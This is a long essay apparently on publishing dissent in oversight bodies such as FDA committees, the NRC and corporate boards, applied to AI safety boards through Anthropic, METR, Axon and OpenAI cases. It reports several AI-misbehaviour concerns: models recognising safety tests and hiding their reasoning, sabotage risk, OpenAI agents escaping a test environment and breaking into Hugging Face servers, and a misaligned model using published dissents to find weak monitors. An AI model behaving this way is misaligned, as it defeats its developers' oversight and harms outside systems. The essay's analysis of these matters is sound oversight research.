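An FDA advisory committee usually meets for a day. Its members are mostly doctors and scientists from outside the agency, along with patient and consumer representatives. They question the company and FDA staff, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They all vote by pressing a button during the same short period. After the tally appears, each member states and explains their vote. The FDA then makes the decision and can reject the advice.

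FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises against secret ballots because each expert's opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, also list the fear of collusion between experts and drug companies among the reasons for voting openly.

Members' spoken explanations of their votes show how firmly they hold their views. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examines the cancer drug committee's transcripts from 2008 to 2022. Members explained 97% of their 1,021 votes, and in 9.3% of those explanations they described the choice as difficult. One member said it had been "51-49 in my head". If a safety board published only a 3–2 tally, readers could not tell whether any members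 had nearly voted the other way.

Greenberg and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no vote usually captures what members think. They assume that members who mentioned no difficulty felt fairly confident. That assumption may be too generous, because experts speaking in public have a reason to sound confident.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on admitted hoping someone else would start. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting because it feared that early votes were influencing later ones.

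*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) used the switch from voting in turn to voting simultaneously to measure how much panel members influence each other's votes. It covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs, from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously.

The drop could have other causes, such as harder questions in later years. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which every member has a private impression of the drug and some members also take earlier votes into account. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree when nobody can copy, and the exact order of the older votes to test whether members tended to follow the people before them.

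They estimate that about half of members were willing to vote against their own impression if earlier votes pointed the other way. Earlier votes changed only about 9% of the votes cast in turn, because they usually supported what the member already thought. With about 13 people voting on the average question, that is roughly one changed vote per question.

One changed vote can make a committee look much more united than it is. Newham and Midjord simulated committees judging a drug that seemed equally likely to deserve approval or rejection. The committees were unanimous 9% of the time when members voted simultaneously and 25% of the time when they voted in turn. They were also more likely to judge the drug correctly when voting simultaneously, especially when the evidence was weak. Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's private impression was right about 80% of the time, the same accuracy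 as on the imaginary safety board of five.

Temporary members were more likely than regular members to be people who follow others' votes (55% against 38%). A safety board that insists on voting aloud in turn should therefore ask its newest members first, though collecting written votes would be simpler and better.

### Better discussion, and perhaps safer drugs

Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, think copying is only part of the explanation. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting have less reason to take an active part in the discussion. If everyone will vote at once, members have to find out beforehand what the others know.

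Transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016 support this. After the switch, members directed more of their questions to one another, shared speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of subjects. The wider discussion statistically accounts for about half of the fall in unanimous votes. If Chan and Markou are right, a safety board should announce its voting method before the discussion starts.

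They also checked what happened to the drugs the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| Later event | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning added | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
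| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan as saying that such decisions are "more than twice as effective". The data don't support that much confidence. Chance could explain the difference in withdrawals, since there were only eleven. The fall in new boxed warnings is too large to be due to chance, and it remained after Chan and Markou allowed for newer drugs having spent less time on sale. But every committee switched in the same month, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about that time, and in September 2007 Congress gave it new powers over drug safety.

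Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every influence either. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices and found that members who spoke later in the discussion were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Discussion is still worth keeping, because Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate.

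The FDA's record shows that named votes and frequent dissent are compatible. After the agency switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, about seven votes in ten were split, although theory predicts that experts will hide disagreement in front of an audience. One likely reason is that the FDA's committee members, unlike those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, don't work for the organisation they advise. The FDA published named votes both before and after the switch, so comparing the two periods doesn't show the effect of publication.

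### When the FDA rejects the advice

Daval, Teng and colleagues reviewed 409 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched 88% of the votes (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 they had opposed.

The count of 20 approvals overstates how often the FDA simply rejected advice. The median wait between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, long enough for companies to produce new evidence, but the FDA seldom called the committee back to look at it.

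A divided committee has less influence. According to Chan and Markou, the FDA follows about 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. The gap is reasonable if a split vote reflects weaker evidence. But a chief executive who wants to release a model against a safety board's advice would likewise find it easier after a 3–2 vote than a 5–0 one. Board members may therefore hide their doubts to give the recommendation more force.

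The best-known case of the FDA rejecting its advisers' view concerns aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted that the company's favourable trial was not good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it removed a protein from the brain, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA explained this different argument publicly but had never asked the committee to vote on it. Three members resigned, and the manufacturer later gave up the drug. Publishing the vote didn't stop the approval, but it showed the public that the FDA had gone against its advisers.

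An agency can avoid such embarrassment by asking for advice less often. Daval and colleagues found that FDA committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. They couldn't establish why, though the cost of meetings may be one reason. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the FDA must either refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or summarise in its decision letter why it didn't. An AI developer that published its safety board's votes would need a similar rule to stop it from keeping its most doubtful releases away from the board.

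Whoever chooses the members has some control over the vote. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that in July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were beneficial and safe. The result was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Readers could see that the vote was close, but they would also need to know who picked the panel and why. The FDA (2026) began recruiting new voting members across its committees in September.

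When the FDA approves a drug, the same section of the U.S. Code requires it to publish a summary review that notes disagreements within its own review team and how the agency resolved them. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug centre, Janet Woodcock, decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of her reviewers. A senior official, Ellis Unger, appealed to the FDA's commissioner, who upheld Woodcock's decision in writing. The agency released the papers with the approval, so patients and doctors could read Unger's case against the drug and the replies to it.

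Safety boards could copy this rule more easily than the public vote. It covers employees, does not require a ballot, and makes the organisation explain what it did about the disagreement. But the rule applies only when the FDA approves a drug, so if managers reject a drug that staff wanted to approve, the public may never find out.

### Commissioners and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

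The NRC has five commissioners when every seat is filled. They vote in writing on most policy questions, usually with comments, and the agency publishes the votes after the decision. In February 2012 they voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In his published dissent, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, called for a binding commitment to make the safety changes prompted by the 2011 Fukushima accident before the reactors started operating.

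NRC engineers and inspectors don't vote on such decisions, but they can formally object in two ways. They can refuse to concur with a draft document, or file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2015) describes such an opinion as a "conscientious expression" of a judgment that differs from an established view, practice or decision. Contractors can also file one.

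A differing professional opinion goes to the director of the office responsible, who appoints a small panel of staff not involved in the original decision. The person who filed the opinion can suggest one of the panel's members. The panel interviews that person, studies the issue and writes a report. The director then makes a decision and has to give reasons. The person who filed the opinion can appeal, normally to the NRC's most senior staff official, the executive director for operations.

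NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) documents a dissent that went through every stage of the process, including an appeal. Ralph Architzel, an NRC employee, disagreed with how the agency planned to close a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris would clog a reactor's emergency cooling pumps after a pipe broke. The panel reported in March 2009, and the executive director answered the appeal in a 12-page memo that November. In March 2010, Architzel asked the NRC to publish the file, and it did so in June.

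He therefore got a reasoned answer from the top of the agency, but the public waited more than a year after the panel's report to read it. The NRC (2004) had set a 120-day limit for deciding a case, with extensions for complex ones, and appeals take more time. An AI company could release two new models in the same time.

The NRC usually publishes only a short summary when a case closes. It releases the full file if the employee wants it to and nothing in the file must be withheld. Giving employees this choice protects those who would not object if they expected publicity, but cases can still become public. In 2014 the Associated Press obtained a differing opinion by Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Peck thought Diablo Canyon should shut down until its owner proved that the plant could withstand nearby earthquakes. The press reported his objection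 before the NRC had decided his appeal.

Few employees use either procedure. Charts on an NRC poster show no more than 25 refusals to concur in any year from 2007 to 2019, in an agency of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people. Differing professional opinions are rarer still. The numbers may be low because staff settle most disagreements informally, as the NRC asks them to try first. Staff do have frequent chances to object. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* describes one draft inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors had to review.

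Fear of reprisal is another possible reason. A 2018 internal NRC study reported that some employees who had used the procedures believed that doing so had damaged their careers, and that others stayed silent because they expected the same. These beliefs don't prove retaliation, since an employee can lose a promotion for other reasons, but they can still discourage people from objecting.

The NRC has tried to repair the system several times. One review panel had to look for employees whose objections had improved safety but who had received too little recognition. In a later review, the agency collected staff complaints about the procedures and drafted changes to address the most common ones. The problem evidently persisted, because when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought together former commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture, one of the four sessions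 covered differing opinions and related matters. A safety board with a formal right to object could have the same trouble, and a small company would find it harder than the NRC to move a dissenter away from an angry manager.

### Company boards that speak with one voice

Company directors argue in private and then publicly support the board's decision. Investors want to know what the company will do, and executives may be less frank with directors who might repeat their remarks outside. But directors can be personally liable for some decisions, which gives them a reason to record dissent in the minutes. Under the model statute that many American states follow, directors who attend a meeting are presumed to agree with its decision unless they record a dissent or an abstention. A safety board could adopt the same rule, so that members who stayed silent would share responsibility for the decision.

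Since late 2004, China's stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose when independent directors, who are not executives, vote against a proposal or abstain, along with their reasons. This gives researchers a rare chance to study directors whose dissents become public. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied these votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so a badly run company or a poor proposal can't explain why one director objected and another didn't.

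Chinese directors whose age and reputation suggested they had more at stake in their future careers were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished by regulators. At the Federal Reserve, concern for reputation seems to have made newcomers less likely to dissent. The effect may depend on who will be offering the next job. Shareholders and regulators wanted the Chinese directors to stand up to management. If other AI companies preferred to hire researchers who didn't make trouble, publishing dissents and split votes would discourage dissent.

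Jiang and colleagues also found that companies became better governed and more transparent after a dissent, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it. Dissenting directors rarely had the votes to stop a proposal, but they showed outsiders which proposals to examine.

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) gives a less encouraging account of the same system. Directors dissented more often after the chair who had appointed them had left, or in the last 60 days before they or the chair departed. Dissenters were also more likely to stop serving as directors altogether, and share prices fell by about 1% when a dissent became public. Both studies could be right if dissent helps some careers and ends others, but a director can't know in advance which will happen. The timing suggests that many directors wait until they have less to lose by objecting.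 Safety board members who need executives to reappoint them might also wait a long time before they object.

### Disclosure when a director resigns

American companies don't have to publish their directors' votes, but public companies must explain some resignations under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a director leaves because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement within four business days. It must also file any letter the director wrote about the disagreement, show the director its own account, and publish any reply disputing that account.

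Companies have tried to read the rule narrowly. Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in May 2006, angry about how the company had investigated leaks by directors. Hewlett-Packard reported his resignation but not the reason, because it considered his quarrel to be with the chairman and not with the company. The SEC rejected that argument in 2007 and ordered the company not to repeat the violation.

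Even when companies comply, the public learns nothing about a director who votes no and stays. Directors who want to warn investors through this rule have to give up their seat, and the board then loses the person most likely to object next time. A director who leaves "for personal reasons" may trigger no explanation. The decision may also be final by the time the notice appears.

Item 5.02 applies to directors of companies such as Alphabet and Meta, and would apply to directors of any other AI developer that listed its shares in the United States. It doesn't cover members of a safety board who are not directors. Researchers who leave AI companies sometimes publish their reasons, but the rule doesn't require the companies to publish them.

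### Must anyone answer the dissent?

In all these systems someone can object, but only some of them oblige the decision-maker to reply.

| Who dissents | What the public learns | Must the decision-maker answer? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA committee member | Name, vote and reasons, on the day | The FDA must record the reasons for its decision, but need not answer each member |
| FDA reviewer | The disagreement, if the FDA approves the drug | Yes, the published review must say how the agency resolved it |
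| NRC commissioner | Name, vote and usually comments | No, the majority decides |
| NRC employee | A summary, and sometimes the full file | Yes, in writing, with a right of appeal |
| Independent director in China | Name, vote and reasons | No, though investors and regulators may respond |
| US company director | The disagreement, if it causes a resignation | The company must describe it, and the director can reply |

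A member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can manage without a reply to her dissent because she has a vote and needs only two colleagues to agree with her to win. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so they depend much more on getting an answer. Publishing their dissents without requiring OpenAI's leadership to respond would let more people read their objections but give them little influence over the release.

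The NRC's procedure for answering dissents is too slow for a model due for release next week. A company could require a short reply before release and a fuller one later. For example, if a board member writes that the testers stopped after two days, the chief executive could order more testing or explain in a paragraph why two days were enough.

A decision-maker can also reply without addressing the objection, as the FDA did over aducanumab. NRC employees can appeal an evasive answer, and departing US directors can publish a letter correcting the company's account. A safety board member would need a similar right to respond, preferably before the release and without having to resign.

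## What AI developers have revealed of their internal disagreements

AI companies have sometimes let outsiders see that their experts disagreed, though usually in some form other than a vote. Anthropic has published critics' reviews of its risk reports, and one of them mentions a dispute among senior staff. At OpenAI, a dispute involving safety researchers became public after the company fired them. The clearest split vote comes from Axon, which makes the Taser, and resigning board members disclosed the count.

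### Axon's 8–4 vote

In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board, which advised the company on police technology, considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use the drones only where one might save an officer from firing a gun. Members voted 8–4 against the trial. They knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also insisted on the controls a responsible trial would need. They had just begun writing a public report on the proposal and their deliberations.

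On Thursday 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Board members had pleaded with the company to pull back, and nine of them resigned the following Monday. In their letter, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they disclosed the vote and accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the same day that Axon was pausing the project. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had intended the announcement to "initiate a conversation".

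Supporters of publication could cite this sequence, since a private 8–4 vote didn't stop Axon from announcing something more ambitious, and the company backed down once the dispute was public. But the vote count probably had little to do with the reversal. Nine resignations within four days of a controversial announcement would have made news without it, and Axon was already facing criticism of the plan itself.

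The vote also concerned a smaller plan than the one that made members resign. Eight members voted against the trial, but nine resigned over the plan Axon announced, so at least one of them had not opposed the trial. Someone who knew only the 8–4 tally would have underestimated the opposition to the announced plan.

The nine also credited the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Nobody had to resign over those decisions. Successes like these attract much less attention than public breaks, so a list of famous disputes will make private advice look less effective than it is.

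### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviews

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model will act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible for the company's models at the time, mainly Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed the first for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second.

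Both sets of reviewers accepted the risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a later account by people who worked on the report, says that the internal reviewers had all the information the report's team had, did their own analysis of many of the results and disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

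METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the disagreement in much more detail than a vote could. For each major claim, METR asked separately whether Anthropic had presented enough evidence, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded an objection "significant" if it raised real doubt about a claim without threatening the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably have changed that conclusion.

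METR listed nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones. Of the 16 claims it rated, it agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two. If METR had only voted on the report, it would have voted yes, and readers would not have learned about its 12 objections.

The main disagreement was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning while carrying out a complex task. METR mostly accepted this, but pointed out that some kinds of misbehaviour might not need complex reasoning. A model might learn to recognise a safety test without writing down that it had done so, and its good behaviour in the test would then be weaker evidence of safety. METR still considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Anyone who read that in 2025 could see that this reassurance would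 weaken as models improved, which they couldn't have learned from a published "yes" alone.

### Objections that disappear before publication

An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor objections and six significant ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them by revising its report, so the total fell from 23 to 12, including some new ones. We know about the earlier objections only because METR mentioned the count in a footnote.

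At least one of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. A private objection was enough to prompt the changes, though Anthropic also knew that METR would publish a review.

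METR also tried to find out whether staff would contradict the company's answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who gave no sign of any substantial inconsistency. One volunteer is too few to show whether other staff had doubts.

A company that publishes criticism from its own staff may be tempted to cut the strongest points. Anthropic edited its internal team's review before releasing it. METR received both an unredacted draft of that review and the edited version, so it could have noticed unfair cuts. However, METR published a judgment only on the redactions to the main report, which it found reasonable. Anthropic could get more credit for publishing internal criticism if it asked the outside reviewer to vouch for the cuts to the internal review too.

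The pilot was easier in one respect because no release depended on it. Anthropic (2025) stated that the report was not "load-bearing" under its scaling policy, because Opus 4 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold. The company might not have let two teams dispute its conclusions for two months if a launch had depended on the outcome.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In 2026, METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's safety arguments, both about Claude Opus 4.6. It published a review of the company's sabotage report in March (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed the part of the February Risk Report that covers automated research, meaning AI doing the work of scientists and engineers (METR, 2026).

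| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 | Very low risk, not negligible | Yes | Mostly adequate, with three significant objections |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk, not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims weak without more analysis |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Yes | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

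METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the February report. It agreed in May (the "yes" in the last row) because it had since tested the model itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The March review also relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident.

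None of that evidence existed when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusion in February. Judging dissenters by later events can also make a sound dissent look mistaken. If a safety board member had voted against Opus 4.6 in February because the evidence was too weak, she would have looked wrong by May, when nothing bad had happened, even though on METR's account she was right about the evidence.

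METR's review was also slow compared with the pace of releases. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft list of objections on 25 March, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review covered.

Anthropic had the right to veto the May review and didn't use it. It also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive details but not block publication. In all three cases METR accepted the overall conclusion, so nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat a review that rejected it. Anthropic's scaling policy now protects outside reviewers from such vetoes, but only in reviews under its full procedure.

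### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains something close to a vote on a determination under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

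Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and said afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

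According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that wasn't accurate. One of the five had never directly answered that the threshold was unmet, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. The correct result was that 15 people thought it unlikely and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to fix the sentence, and it published two versions of its review, one written as if the correction had already been made. It recommended the other version to readers, which lets them see an objection that succeeded.

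Anthropic published the first answers in the model's system card. But someone who read only the Risk Report would have seen a unanimous group, without learning that almost a third of its members had at first answered differently. Supreme Court justices also switch sides between their private vote and the published ruling, and the final count can't show whether they were persuaded or worn down.

METR thought that contacting the five might have made them feel pressure to give a reassuring answer, though it saw no reason in the summaries it was shown to suspect strong pressure. Even neutral conversations could have skewed the result, because nobody went back to the eleven people who answered "unlikely". If two of them had also misread the question, and would have given a higher probability had they understood it, their mistakes would have stayed in the result while mistakes in the other direction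 were corrected. Anthropic could have avoided this by clarifying the question and asking all 16 people again in writing.

The answer options were also too coarse to support the conclusion. If all 16 participants had put the chance that the model could replace a researcher at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then truthfully have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low risk". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

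The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. If someone who wants a release drafts the question a safety board votes on, the wording could likewise produce an impressive tally, so outsiders would need to see the exact question as well as the count.

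In one respect, Anthropic disclosed less in February than it had in October. It gave METR an internal review of the Risk Report, which METR listed as nonpublic evidence. The public could therefore read an outside critic's view of the argument but not the views of the company's own critics.

### A review written by Claude

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but was less certain than before.

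This report included a review by an AI model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. Claude finished in 24 minutes. It first pointed out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful.

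Claude wrote that one section of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when it could have described the incident in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time, but it published the report anyway.

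Along with the risk determination, Anthropic disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against the higher rating, a choice described as "genuinely contested". This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that an AI developer's leading staff disagreed about a risk determination. But the public learned less than it does from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which publishes a vote count and both sides' reasons. The disclosure doesn't show whether one senior person objected or half of them did, or whether some wanted a level higher than "low".

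Anthropic acknowledged another disagreement in the report's section on automated research, writing that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of severe harm. The range of estimates would have been more useful. A range of 1% to 3% would mean that staff disagree very little, while a range of 1% to 50% would suggest that some of them think the company is taking an enormous gamble.

An AI reviewer can search more internal messages in half an hour than a person could read in weeks, and may find doubts that never reached a formal document. But Anthropic trained this reviewer, wrote its instructions and controlled whether anyone would see the result. The report was partly about whether models like Claude can be trusted, and Claude's own review can't settle that. Claude's task was also narrower than a dissenting board member's, because Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the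 company's records, not to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The people who lost the argument could have explained their reasons better than Claude could.

Staff may also write differently if they know that an AI reviewer will read their messages and might publicly report their disagreements. Swank, Swank and Visser's model predicts that when a committee's official meetings become public, its members will hold their real discussions elsewhere. Anthropic's staff might similarly move their arguments from Slack to conversations in person.

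### A mistake that needed no dissent

The August report also corrected the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning. But it acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low.

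A published split vote in February would probably not have exposed this. People can't disagree about the safety of a platform that nobody has thought to assess, and METR hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. The imaginary board of five illustrates the same problem, since its unanimous vote means little if all the members rely on the same incomplete report.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought it should request one next time. He found several of the company's arguments weaker than he had expected and would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Yet the report moderately improved his overall view because the company had volunteered so many embarrassing failures, though he was assuming that Anthropic wasn't silently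 leaving out the worst. Mowshowitz read most of the 186-page document, so he is not a typical member of the public. But his reaction shows that candour can raise a reader's trust in a company while lowering his confidence in its safety arguments.

### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI faced a comparable decision in the same month, when it slowed work on Astra, the model it later rated "Critical" for cyberattack capability. It did not disclose at the time who had made that decision, so outsiders couldn't tell what part its Safety Advisory Group had played. The group might have unanimously recommended the slowdown or split, or the chief executive might have acted before it gave any advice. Knowing which of these happened would help people predict how OpenAI will behave next time, when the commercial cost of waiting may be higher. If the advisers insisted on the slowdown, the company has a working check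 on its leadership, but if the chief executive decided on his own, the next chief executive might not do the same.

Nobody can estimate from such scattered disclosures how often safety boards split. Two companies' boards might each make 50 decisions a year, with one splitting on five of them and the other on 30. If a split became public only when a member resigned over it, each company might have one known case, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that the boards were equally divided.

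The disclosed cases are also unusual. Anthropic published reviews by people who accepted its conclusion, while the members of Axon's board spoke out after relations had broken down. Neither is an ordinary 3–2 vote after which everyone goes back to work. A publication rule would mostly reveal disagreements of that ordinary kind, and these companies' records contain almost no evidence of what happens when the public sees them.

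The reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are also poor evidence on whether publication changes a release, because they appeared when both models were already in use. The reviewers could influence only the wording of the reports and the company's later practice.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

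The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

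Outsiders can't tell from these two accounts who is right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The accounts are compatible on some points, since Korbak's conversations with METR could be what OpenAI meant by mishandling sensitive information.

The dispute was about sharing information, not a vote on a particular model, but it may still affect how freely people dissent. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff don't need proof of retaliation to become more careful. If colleagues suspect that Korbak lost his job for being too frank with an evaluator, they have a reason to tell evaluators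 less.

Clear permission would remove some of that fear. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, the two organisations agreed which METR staff could see the confidential material, and those people could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. An employee who answers a question there has much less reason to wonder whether the company will later call the answer a leak. Before writing a dissent, a board member would need the same certainty, including about who may read the full version and who decides what to remove from the public one.

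## Publication rules for release and scaling decisions

Under a written publication rule, a safety board member would know before objecting who would read her objection and when. Central banks and courts have such rules, but AI developers can't copy them unchanged, because a safety board's work differs from setting interest rates or judging appeals.

Board members are usually employees, chosen by the executives whose plans they review. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses could lose lucrative future payouts, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* A member who owns shares in her company could also lose money if her published warning frightened investors. These risks are a good reason to leave names out of published dissents. They are also a reason to send dissents to someone the executives don't employ, because executives can probably find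 out who objected even if the company publishes nothing.

Unlike a dissent about interest rates, a published dissent about a model's safeguards might help someone get past them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) worry about disclosures reaching competitors, attackers and misaligned models, meaning AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. A misaligned model that read a published dissent could learn which of its monitors the staff distrusted. These risks are reasons to hold back technical details.

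At OpenAI one executive makes the final decision, so a member of the Safety Advisory Group can't win by persuading a majority. Publishing her objection could give it some of the influence her vote lacks. Publishing a split would also weaken the decision's authority less than it weakens a court ruling's, since nobody expects a release to be reversed because one adviser retires. But advisers don't have to take responsibility for the outcome, so it's easier for them to object for show.

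The harms that safety boards worry about most are rare and may take a long time to appear. Suppose a member opposes ten releases because she believes each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If she is right about all ten, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no disaster follows, and outsiders would then probably decide that she worries too much. If the true risk is 1% per release, the chance of no disaster is 90%. Publishing her votes could therefore damage her reputation even if her risk estimates are correct. She can partly protect herself by predicting things that people can check sooner, such as how quickly attackers will get past a filter.

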